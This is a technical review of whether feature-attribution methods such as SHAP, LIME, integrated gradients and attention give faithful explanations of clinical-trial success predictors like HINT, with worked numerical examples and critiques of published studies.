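# Are explanations of clinical-trial success predictions faithful to the model?

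## Trial-success models and what it means to explain one

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people according to a plan its sponsor sets in advance. A trial-success model takes a description of that plan and outputs the probability that the trial will succeed, under a stated definition of success. Many recent models are deep neural networks, and a user cannot tell from their weights why one trial scored 0.3 and another 0.7. Developers therefore often add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the prediction produced by a separate method after training. This is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. Some readers interpret these numbers as the model's reasons and others as advice about what to change in the trial, and each interpretation needs separate evidence.

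### Phases, registries and the decisions at stake

Drug trials usually run in three phases. Phase 1 is small and mainly checks safety. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3, which regulators require, is large and expensive, and typically compares the drug with current standard treatment. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human testing, and regulators approve around 12% of drug candidates, according to a Reuters report of 7 October 2026 that KSL published.

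Sponsors describe their trials in public registries. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, held 369,700 records when Fu, Huang and colleagues (2022) collected training data from it for *HINT*. Each entry gives the drugs, the disease, the phase and the eligibility criteria, which are sentences stating who may enrol (inclusion criteria) and who may not (exclusion criteria). Sponsors write most of this before the first patient enrols, so a forecaster can use it.

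*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (Doane, 2025) describes how success estimates help a company decide whether to progress, accelerate or terminate a programme. Companies often build these estimates from industry-wide success rates and interviews with their own experts, who may have a stake in the project. One newer vendor, the start-up QuantHealth, simulates how patients respond to a drug and markets its platform as a way to test alternative trial designs before enrolment begins (Buntz, 2026, *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond*).

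A company deciding whether to fund a trial needs an accurate probability of success, but in principle it can ignore how the model produced it. People start to rely on explanations when the company wants to redesign the trial, because it then needs to know what would raise that probability.

### Completion, endpoint, approval

Researchers use the word "success" for at least three outcomes: the trial runs to its planned end, the trial meets its primary endpoint, or the drug wins approval. The primary endpoint is the measurement that the sponsor named in advance as the test of the drug, such as the percentage of patients whose blood pressure comes under control. Trials often succeed by one of these definitions and fail by another. Many finish on schedule but show that the drug does not work, and a drug can meet its endpoint but fail to win approval because of side effects or because a competitor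 has since raised the standard it must meet.

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) predicts whether a trial completes or terminates early. The published version of *HINT* predicts whether a trial meets its primary endpoint, and an earlier preprint (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also had a version that predicts whether a drug will pass all three phases. *A Scoping Review of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Clinical Trial Risk Assessment* (Teodoro, Naderi and colleagues, 2025) covers 142 studies, including 23 on "phase success" and 16 on likelihood of approval. The reviewers define phase success as advancing to the next phase, but observe that in practice these methods predict whether a trial completes or stops early.

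Even a single research team can change its definition of success. In the preprint, Fu and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the registry listed a p-value below 0.05 for its primary outcome. For the journal version, staff at IQVIA, a company that provides clinical-research services, labelled the outcomes by hand, and the dataset grew from 7,062 trials to 17,538. Other writers make it less clear what is being predicted. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction*, for example, builds on HINT but has "approval" in its title.

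An attribution showing that a criterion lowers the chance of success means little unless the reader knows how the model defines success. For example, a criterion that slows recruitment could weigh heavily in a forecast of early termination but hardly at all in a forecast of whether the drug beats placebo.

### How HINT turns a trial into a probability

The Hierarchical Interaction Network (HINT) is a useful example because its designers used several kinds of data and described each part in detail, most fully in the 2021 preprint. HINT takes in the drug molecules, the disease codes and the text of the eligibility criteria, and converts each into a vector, a list of 100 numbers.

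A small neural network works along the bonds of the drug molecule and condenses its structure into one vector. If the trial tests several drugs, HINT averages their vectors. HINT represents diseases by their codes in the International Classification of Diseases, which form a hierarchy. For example, the vector for code D41.20, a neoplasm of the right ureter, is a weighted average of that code's own vector and those of the broader categories D41.2 and D41. A language model adapted to clinical text turns each sentence of the criteria into 768 numbers. Further layers combine neighbouring sentences in windows of one, three, five and seven, and compress the result into a single vector.

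Before training HINT on trial outcomes, Fu and colleagues trained six smaller networks on outside knowledge. Five take the molecule and predict its absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity in the body. The sixth takes the disease and predicts "disease risk".

The designers then joined everything in a graph of 13 nodes. There are three input nodes, six for the outside knowledge, three that combine the others, and a final prediction node. The graph passes information along its edges in three rounds, with the update rule

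H⁽ˡ⁾ = ReLU( B⁽ˡ⁾ + (V ⊙ A) H⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾ ).

Here H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the 13 node vectors after round l, A records which nodes share an edge, and V gives each edge a strength that HINT computes from the two nodes it joins. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, W and B are weights learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A last layer converts the prediction node's vector into the forecast, a number between 0 and 1.

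The disease-risk network takes only the disease as input and learns from how past trials in that disease turned out. The auxiliary dataset behind it lists 16,356 combinations of diseases with their historical success rates. If an attribution gives "disease" the largest share of a low score for a cancer trial, this may reflect little more than how often past cancer trials failed. A sponsor could not act on that base rate, and it would contain no information about the tumour. The disease vector also reaches the prediction along another path, where it is combined with the drug and the criteria, so more specific knowledge could affect the prediction too, but we can't tell how much from the architecture alone.

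Labels on other parts of the network can also mislead. When a sponsor keeps a molecule secret, HINT estimates the missing drug vector from the disease and criteria vectors, so any importance attributed to "the drug" belongs to the disease and the criteria. The final round of training also adjusts the pretrained networks, so the node that started as a toxicity predictor may no longer track toxicity.

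The HINT preprint reports ROC-AUCs of 0.817, 0.761 and 0.726 for phases 1, 2 and 3. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random success above a random failure, and 0.5 is chance. The journal version, which uses a larger dataset, emphasizes F1 instead, with scores of 0.665, 0.620 and 0.847. F1 combines the share of predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes that the model predicted. If F1 treats success as the positive class, as the labels suggest, a rule that predicts success for every trial would score about 0.71 in phases 1 and 2. It would score about 0.86 in phase 3, where 854 of the 1,140 test trials succeeded. These scores are all higher than HINT's, so HINT's F1 scores do not show that it can tell successful trials from failures. The ROC-AUC figures are better evidence that it can.

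Later models on other datasets are not dramatically stronger. Doane reports an ROC-AUC of 0.74 for a model built on a biomedical language model. Shen found that two large language models, prompted with the protocol, predicted trial completion with balanced accuracies of 61% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on completed trials and the accuracy on terminated trials. Even a perfect explanation of a weak forecast would not make the forecast more accurate.

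### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *HINT*, a summary for IQVIA, Xiao, Huang and colleagues list interpretability among the limitations of the HINT model they designed, because its internal interactions are so complex. Anyone who adds an explanation afterwards needs a standard for judging it, and the usual one comes from a paper about language processing.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output. An explanation can have one without the other. Suppose an explanation says that HINT lowered a trial's predicted chance of success because the planned enrolment was too small. This is plausible, since small trials often fail to detect real benefits, but it cannot be faithful because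 enrolment size is not among HINT's inputs.

Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, because people trust it when they should not. They also rule out the most natural check, which is to ask experts whether the explanation looks right. Experts can judge only whether it is plausible, because judging whether it is faithful would require them to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. This is a problem in drug development, where the people who review an attribution are often clinicians with firm views about why trials fail.

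Showing that an explanation helps people make better decisions also doesn't establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no relation to how the system reached its answers.

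Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of models that come with a built-in explanation. HINT's edge strengths resemble such an explanation, since the preprint describes them as measuring each edge's importance. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat that description as a claim that still needs testing. They don't require perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will deviate from it somewhere. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs.

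Some writers use "interpretability" in another sense. *Uncertainty Quantification on Clinical Trial Outcome Prediction* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2024) modifies HINT so that it gives no prediction when its confidence is low. The article on "approval" prediction mentioned above credits the same technique with making the model more interpretable. Abstention may well help a user decide which forecasts to rely on, but it doesn't explain how the model made them.

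### Three questions that are easy to run together

People who ask why a trial scored badly may want to know what the model used to reach the score, how the score would change if an input changed, or how the real trial would fare if its design changed.

Cancer protocols show the difference. Many require histological confirmation, meaning that a laboratory has examined tissue or cells and found cancer. Shen found that past trials with this requirement ended early clearly more often than others. A model could well learn that pattern and give a lower score to a new trial whose protocol has a sentence stating this requirement. A faithful attribution would then correctly give that sentence a negative share.

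Deleting the histology sentence might not raise the score by much. The disease code and a dozen other phrases also identify the trial as a cancer trial, and a model that has used all of these clues may barely react to losing one. Still, what a model uses and how it responds to edits are closely linked, and some researchers define one through the other. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of the explanations that language models give for their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. That test is sensible, but the histology example shows why we should not treat a sentence's share of the credit as a forecast of what editing it will do.

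Changing the actual trial is different from editing its description. If a sponsor dropped the requirement, the trial would probably admit some patients without cancer, which would be unlikely to improve its chances of success. The sentence is associated with early termination because it identifies a type of trial that often stops early, so the type of trial is a confounder. A sponsor could have a perfectly faithful explanation and a correct prediction of how the score would respond to the edit, and still make the trial worse by acting on them.

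### Forecasts by simulation

Companies already sell forecasts of trial results and reasons for them. The Reuters report describes firms that run virtual trials on simulated patients, which is a different technique from HINT's. It also describes drugmakers that use such tools to assess candidates before committing money. One firm, BioinvestGPT of Copenhagen, gave Reuters its analyses of several high-profile trials in July, before the results were known. Five of the six forecasts that could be checked by October were correct. The correct forecasts included the failure of Novartis's del-desiran, a muscular dystrophy drug for which the company's chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year.

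Giving forecasts to a journalist in advance is good practice because it rules out the suspicion that the firm fitted its story to the results. But six cases establish very little. Flipping a coin would get five or more right about 11% of the time. If the six were a random sample of the firm's forecasts, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 36% to over 99%. The trials were also high-profile, which may make them easier or harder to call than ordinary ones. Only two of the six were clear successes, if the weak benefit of the heart drug Wainua is counted as a failure, so someone who forecast failure every time would have got four right.

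The firm's co-founder, Bragi Lovetrue, makes a larger claim: "We can pinpoint the reason why a drug is effective and safe". This claim concerns the drug itself and not just the model's calculations. Counting correct forecasts does not test it, because a forecast can be right for the wrong reason. In its one miss, BioinvestGPT expected success for Novartis's pelacarsen, which lowers a cholesterol carrier called lipoprotein(a). After the trial failed, the firm reviewed its analysis and concluded that it had got the mechanism wrong by leaving out inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. Had the drug worked for some unrelated reason, the forecast would have counted as correct even though the explanation was wrong.

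The base-rate problem also arises with a forecast whose outcome was still unknown in October 2026. BioinvestGPT predicts that two phase 3 trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab will fail, giving as the reason that the drug is "suboptimal" for those patients. Diana Gallagher, who heads clinical development in immunology at Biogen, told Reuters that only two biologic drugs have ever won approval for lupus, so algorithms relying on historical data could lean towards a negative result. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and Reuters does not establish how far BioinvestGPT's simulation depends on such data. Still, if the trials do fail, the forecast will count as correct whether it rested on the drug's biology or on the poor record of lupus trials.

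## How feature attributions are computed

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. This is easy when the model adds up its inputs, because each one has a fixed effect. In a deep network, the effect of one input usually depends on the others, so the method needs a rule for dividing their combined effect. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, takes its rule from game theory.

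### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payout among players who earned it jointly. *Practical guide to SHAP analysis* (Ponce‐Bobadilla, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), a tutorial for drug developers, illustrates his solution with three drugs that together produce a response in 90% of patients. Drug A alone produces a response in 40%, but adding it to the other two only raises the rate from 80% to 90%. Shapley's method adds the drugs one at a time, records how much each one raises the response rate, and averages these increases over every possible order. This gives drug A about 21 of the 90 percentage points, drug B 33 and drug C 36.

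To explain a prediction, we treat the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payout. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed this in 2010, according to the tutorial, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it popular. They introduced SHAP, which is now a family of methods and a software package for estimating Shapley values. The Shapley value of input i is

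φᵢ = Σ ( |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ),

where the sum runs over every set T of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set. Here d is the number of inputs, |T| is the number in T, and the exclamation mark means a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The term v(T) is the model's output when the inputs in T have their real values and stand-ins replace the rest. The second bracket is therefore what input i adds when it joins T. The first bracket is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of T come before i.

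When an attribution method treats an input as absent, it replaces the input's value with one from background data. The background can be a single reference trial or a sample of past trials. With a sample, the method fills in the missing values from each trial in turn and averages the model's outputs.

Shapley proved that, once somebody has chosen v, only this formula satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole payout. For a prediction, this is the difference between the output for the case and the output for the background.
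- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set receive the same value.
- Null player: an input that never changes the output receives zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, each input's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Ponce‐Bobadilla and colleagues conclude that SHAP values are a "fair and unbiased" measure of each input's contribution. The values are fair in Shapley's sense, but the axioms only govern how v is divided among the inputs. They don't establish whether v sensibly describes the model when some inputs are missing, and they don't cover errors in estimating the values.

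### A trial with three inputs

Suppose a trial-success model computes its output, in per cent, as

40 + 20S + 10M + 10SM − 15E.

S is 1 if the trial has a large sponsor, M is 1 if it has many sites, and E is 1 if it has a strict exclusion rule. Each is 0 otherwise. The interaction term 10SM adds 10 points only when the trial has both a large sponsor and many sites.

We want to explain the output for a trial with all three features, against a reference trial with none. The model gives the reference trial 40. With one feature it gives 60 (S), 50 (M) or 25 (E). With two it gives 80 (S and M), 45 (S and E) or 35 (M and E). With all three it gives 40 + 20 + 10 + 10 − 15 = 65. The attributions therefore have to account for a rise of 25 points. There are six orders in which the features can arrive:

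| Order | S adds | M adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, M, E | 60 − 40 = +20 | 80 − 60 = +20 | 65 − 80 = −15 |
| S, E, M | 60 − 40 = +20 | 65 − 45 = +20 | 45 − 60 = −15 |
| M, S, E | 80 − 50 = +30 | 50 − 40 = +10 | 65 − 80 = −15 |
| M, E, S | 65 − 35 = +30 | 50 − 40 = +10 | 35 − 50 = −15 |
| E, S, M | 45 − 25 = +20 | 65 − 45 = +20 | 25 − 40 = −15 |
| E, M, S | 65 − 35 = +30 | 35 − 25 = +10 | 25 − 40 = −15 |
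| Average | +25 | +15 | −15 |

The formula gives the same answer with less repetition. For S, the sets T are the empty set, {M}, {E} and {M, E}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The weighted sum is 20/3 + 30/6 + 20/6 + 30/3 = 25.

In the table, the whole 10-point interaction bonus goes to whichever of S and M is added second. Each is added second in half of the orders, so each receives 5 points on average. The sponsor's 25 is therefore its own 20 plus 5, and the sites' 15 is their own 10 plus 5.

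We can also derive this split from the axioms, without listing any orders. Additivity lets us treat the terms 20S, 10M, 10SM and −15E as four separate models. In the model 10SM, the exclusion rule has no effect, so it gets zero. Sponsor and sites have identical effects, so they get equal amounts, which must add up to 10, or 5 each. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the proof of uniqueness works by breaking any v into all-or-nothing pieces like this one.

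The equal split of the bonus is a convention and isn't derived from the model. A reader who sees only "+25" for the sponsor cannot tell that 5 of those points depend on the sites. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) addresses this with SHAP interaction values, which report the joint effect of each pair of features separately. Here the values would be 20 for the sponsor, 10 for the sites, −15 for the exclusion rule and 10 for the sponsor and sites together.

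### Kernel SHAP, Tree SHAP and Deep SHAP

Three inputs required eight model outputs, one for each set of inputs. Each extra input doubles the number of outputs, so d inputs require 2ᵈ. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs, which require more than a million outputs. Suppose a user of HINT wanted a separate attribution for the drug, the disease and each of 25 sentences of eligibility criteria. Those 27 inputs would require about 134 million outputs. At a thousandth of a second per output, explaining one trial would take about 37 hours, and averaging over many background trials would multiply that time.

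The simplest shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random. The estimate is right on average, but its typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It runs the model on many versions of the case, each with a different set of inputs present, and then fits a formula that simply adds up one number per input:

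g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d,

where each z is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent. A version with k inputs present gets the weight (d − 1) / ( C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ), where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of d. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every version included, the fitted numbers are exactly the Shapley values. In practice Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of the versions, so its values are estimates. In tests on decision trees, it reached a given accuracy with fewer model runs than sampling orders did.

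The versions with nothing present and with everything present have infinite weight, so the formula has to match the model exactly at both. In the three-input example, the other six versions each have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit is 40 + 25S + 15M − 15E. This is exact for the reference trial and the trial we are explaining, but 5 points too high for four of the other six versions. For example, it gives 65 for a trial whose only feature is a large sponsor, where the model gives 60. No formula of this kind could match all eight versions, because it has no interaction term.

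Kernel SHAP works with any model because it only needs to run the model on altered inputs. Tree SHAP is much faster but works only for decision trees and models that add up many trees. A tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf, which holds a number. When an input is absent, Tree SHAP follows both branches at any split on that input and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It goes through the tree once, keeping track of what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each branch, instead of repeating the process for every set. This replaces the factor 2ᵈ in the running time with the square of the tree's depth. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 inputs, in 0.08 seconds. The values are exact for this treatment of absent inputs.

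Neural networks have no such structure, so Deep SHAP approximates their Shapley values. It builds on the earlier method DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity on the case being explained with its activity on a reference input. For each small component of the network, Deep SHAP computes the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input, then multiplies these ratios backwards from the network's output to its inputs. The approximation assumes that the inputs are independent and the network is linear, but deep networks are useful largely because they are nonlinear. Deep SHAP also needs access to the network's internal layers, so an outsider who can only submit trials and see their scores cannot use it.

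Another weakness of DeepLIFT is that it can give different attributions for two networks that produce the same output for every input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) demonstrates this with two small networks. This happens because the chain rule of calculus holds for true gradients but not, in general, for the ratios of finite changes that DeepLIFT multiplies together. Deep SHAP multiplies ratios in the same way, so it probably shares this weakness.

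### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a different method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It is based on the idea that a model may be very complicated overall and still behave simply near a single case.

LIME describes the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a text. It creates altered versions by removing random parts, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. It then fits a weighted linear formula with a limited number of inputs, and the coefficients are the attribution. In symbols, it minimises

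Σ π(z) ( f(z) − g(z) )²,

where f is the model, g is the simple formula and the sum runs over the altered versions z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered version and the original, and the user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls off.

Kernel SHAP is a version of this procedure with different weights. In the three-input trial, changing the weights changes the attributions. If σ is so small that only the original and the versions with one feature removed count, LIME gives the sponsor 65 − 35 = 30, the sites 65 − 45 = 20 and the exclusion rule 65 − 80 = −15. Removing either the sponsor or the sites loses the whole interaction bonus, so LIME credits each with the full bonus, and the three numbers add up to 35 although the output rose by only 25 from the reference trial. If σ is so large that all eight versions count equally, the coefficients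 are 25, 15 and −15. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for leaving choices like this weighting to rules of thumb.

Like Kernel SHAP, LIME only needs to run the model on altered inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to examine a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. This result favors LIME, because the attribution pointed to a flaw that the researchers could confirm in the data.

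LIME's main limitation, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, is that there may be no faithful linear formula if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered versions and showing that figure to the user. This would be useful next to an attribution, though a good fit only shows that the formula matches the model on the kinds of alteration LIME tried.

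### Integrated gradients

A neural network also has gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues show why using the gradient itself as the attribution can fail. For example, a function might rise from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stay flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so the attribution would be zero, even though this input accounts for the entire output.

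Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the actual case:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the network, x is the case and x′ is the baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of F with respect to input i at each point between them.

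In the three-input example, the baseline is the reference trial, so S, M and E all equal α along the line. The gradient for S is 20 + 10M, or 20 + 10α, which averages 25 as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for M is 10 + 10α, which averages 15, and the gradient for E is always −15. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree here but can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the line after the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half. They concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

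The 2017 paper also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples, and proves that the method is unique under different sets of axioms. Choosing the axioms is still a matter of judgement.

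Integrated gradients needs a network whose gradients the user can compute, so it can't be used on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. It takes less computation than exact Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the line usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline whose score is close to zero, such as a black image for an object-recognition network. The reader can then ignore the baseline and treat the attributions as shares of the output. This is hard to do for a trial-success model, because an unremarkable trial should score near the historical success rate, and a trial that scores near zero must have something badly wrong with it. The attributions will therefore usually explain how a trial's score differs from that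 of a reference trial, and the reader needs to know which reference trial was used.

### What "absent" means for a table cell, a word and a molecule

All of these methods compare the case with versions in which one or more inputs are missing. Most models can't accept a missing input, so someone has to choose a replacement.

When an attribution method replaces the value of a tabular feature, such as planned enrolment or number of sites, it usually substitutes the average or a value from background data. Zero is a common default for neural networks, but zero enrolment is not a neutral value for a trial. Because trial features depend on one another, substituting values from other trials can also produce combinations that don't occur in reality, such as a phase 1 trial with 3,000 patients.

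LIME removes a word by deleting it, which can reverse the meaning of eligibility criteria. Deleting "no" from "no prior chemotherapy", for example, leaves a description of the patients the rule was meant to exclude. Deleting whole sentences is safer, but in HINT it would also change which sentences the network combines. Integrated gradients keeps the word in position and shrinks its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a text made of zeros is not a valid input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance.

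Choosing a baseline is harder still for molecules. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and used a baseline molecule whose atom and atom-pair features were all zero. No such molecule exists, and neither do the intermediate ones between it and the real molecule. The attributions still helped them find a defect in the network. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to an architecture that did not fully combine atom and atom-pair information.

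A user of HINT could also replace the whole drug with the estimate HINT makes when a molecule is secret. The drug's attribution would then measure how far the real molecule moves the score from the one HINT would give without knowing the molecule. If the user instead replaced the drug with a vector of zeros or with drugs from past trials, the drug's attribution would measure the change from a different baseline.

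### Why the values add up

Software often displays SHAP values as a series of bars that lead from the average prediction to the prediction for a given case. The bars always end at that prediction, which can be mistaken for confirmation that the explanation is correct.

The methods guarantee this total whatever the model does. In each row of the table above, the three steps go from 40 to 65, so they add up to 25, and so do the three inputs' averages across the rows. Kernel SHAP constrains its regression to produce this total. For integrated gradients, the total follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. An explanation that ignored the model and gave each of the three inputs a third of the 25 points would also add up to 25, but it would show the strict exclusion rule raising the score when the rule lowers it.

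Lundberg and colleagues describe this problem in Saabas, an older attribution method that follows the single order in which a tree tests its inputs. In their example, a small decision tree gives a patient with both cough and fever a risk score of 90, a patient with cough alone 10, and everyone else 0. If the four combinations are equally common, the average score is 25. For a patient with both symptoms, the tree tests for cough first, which raises the expected score from 25 to 50. Fever then raises it to 90. Saabas therefore credits cough with 25 and fever with 40, which correctly adds up to 65, although cough matters more in this model. The Shapley values are 35 for cough and 30 for fever.

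A wrong total can still reveal a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend taking more points along the line if the attributions from integrated gradients don't add up to the correct total. But passing this check isn't evidence of faithfulness, because it tests only the arithmetic.

Agreement with human intuition doesn't provide that evidence either. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a simpler tree, in which cough and fever together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the Shapley answer. The participants could see the whole model, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to asking people who don't understand the model is weaker here. The result supports Shapley's way of sharing credit when the model is known, but it cannot show that an estimate for a deep network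 captures what the network computes.

### Attention weights

Some networks compute numbers that look like feature attributions. An attention mechanism gives each word in a text a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted average of the words' vectors. Treating these weights as the words' importance requires no separate attribution method and no decision about what it means for a word to be "absent".

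Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show how important each word is, using networks that process text word by word in both directions. They compared the weights with two other measures of importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting each word in turn, and found weak agreement. On hospital discharge summaries of patients with anaemia, the rank correlation with the gradient measure was about 0.4, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. It was about 0.8 in a simpler network that handled each word separately, probably because in the more complex network the vector at each position also contains information from the surrounding words, so the weight on that position doesn't apply to that word alone.

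They also searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. One network classified a film review as negative with most of its attention on "waste", and gave the same score when the researchers moved the attention to "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search was too permissive. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights directly, separately for each text, whereas in a working network a trained component produces them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler model that looked at words one by one. On three of four datasets the original weights were much more useful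 than the alternatives, so attention does carry some information about which words matter. In detecting diabetes, for example, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.50 for the alternatives.

The two papers disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that alternative weights exist, and that this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. Their defence of attention is strongest for people who want a plausible explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) objects on more practical grounds that researchers who want to know which inputs mattered already have methods designed for that purpose, so they have little reason to prefer attention. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, says the debate is unlikely to end soon.

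HINT's edge strengths are open to the same doubts, because the nodes they connect may already hold information from elsewhere in the graph.

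## How published trial-success models have been explained

Researchers mostly use SHAP to explain trial-success models. They have applied it to a model made of decision trees, to a language model's input words, and to a simplified copy of a deep network. Others call a model interpretable because it withholds forecasts when its confidence is low, or because it predicts a few intermediate risks before making its forecast. These studies report the models' accuracy in some detail but offer very little evidence that the explanations are faithful. When the researchers judge an explanation at all, they usually ask whether it makes sense to them.

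### SHAP values as editing suggestions

Kavalci and Hartshorn (2023), in *Improving clinical trial design using interpretable machine learning based prediction*, set out a plan for using attributions to redesign trials. Their model predicts whether a trial will end early. They counted completed trials on ClinicalTrials.gov as successes and terminated or withdrawn ones as failures. After they dropped older records, which had many missing values, 112,647 trials remained, about 15% of them failures.

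The model uses gradient-boosted trees rather than a deep network. These are a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs include facts about the trial, such as the number of sites, and thousands of yes-or-no features that record whether a particular phrase appears in the eligibility criteria, such as "dry eye" in the exclusion criteria. The phrases come from CHIA, a public dataset of annotated criteria from 1,000 phase 4 trials, which study drugs already on the market.

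The model reached an ROC-AUC of 0.80 when trained on all phases, but the phase 2 version, which Kavalci and Hartshorn chose to explain, reached only 0.72. Its other scores imply that about 40% of the phase 2 trials it flagged as failures did fail and the rest finished.

Kavalci and Hartshorn propose that a sponsor enter a draft protocol into the model. If the predicted chance of completion is below a chosen threshold, SHAP lists the features that contributed most to the prediction. Clinicians then edit the parts of the protocol those features describe and rerun the model, repeating this until it predicts success. Kavalci and Hartshorn don't show a protocol that has gone through this process, so we don't know whether such edits would move the model's score in the direction the SHAP values suggest. Even if the score rose, that would not show that the trial itself had improved.

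They show SHAP values for three phase 2 trials picked at random from the test set. The outputs appear to be in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of model, where zero means even odds.

The first trial scored 0.23, or about a 56% chance of completion, and did complete. The number of countries, the number of inclusion criteria, and phrases about inflammation and dry eye in the exclusion criteria raised its score. The word "active" in the exclusion criteria and the trial's exclusion of healthy volunteers lowered it. The second trial scored −0.71, or about a 33% chance of completion, and failed. The third scored 0.01, barely above even odds, so the model predicted completion, but the trial failed.

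These attributions also start close to zero, because Kavalci and Hartshorn discarded completed trials from the training data until there were as many failures as successes. The SHAP values therefore explain how a trial differs from an artificial population in which half of all trials fail. The published scores imply that only about a quarter of the real phase 2 trials in the test set failed.

Kavalci and Hartshorn looked most closely at the third trial, where the model was wrong. They found it intuitive that excluding people with an addiction raised the score and that the word "inability" in the exclusion criteria lowered it. They were puzzled by two other large contributions, from the word "confirmed" and a mention of age, both in the inclusion criteria. They called some of the contributions "slightly illogical" and concluded that the phrase features needed more work.

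This is a judgement about plausibility. If the model uses the word "confirmed", a faithful attribution has to show it, even if it looks odd. The word may come from the requirement for histological confirmation and help the model recognise cancer trials, which were among the most likely to fail in this dataset. The researchers could have checked how often the word appears in cancer trials, much as Ribeiro and colleagues checked where "Posting" appeared in their training data. They needed to check the contributions that looked intuitive just as much.

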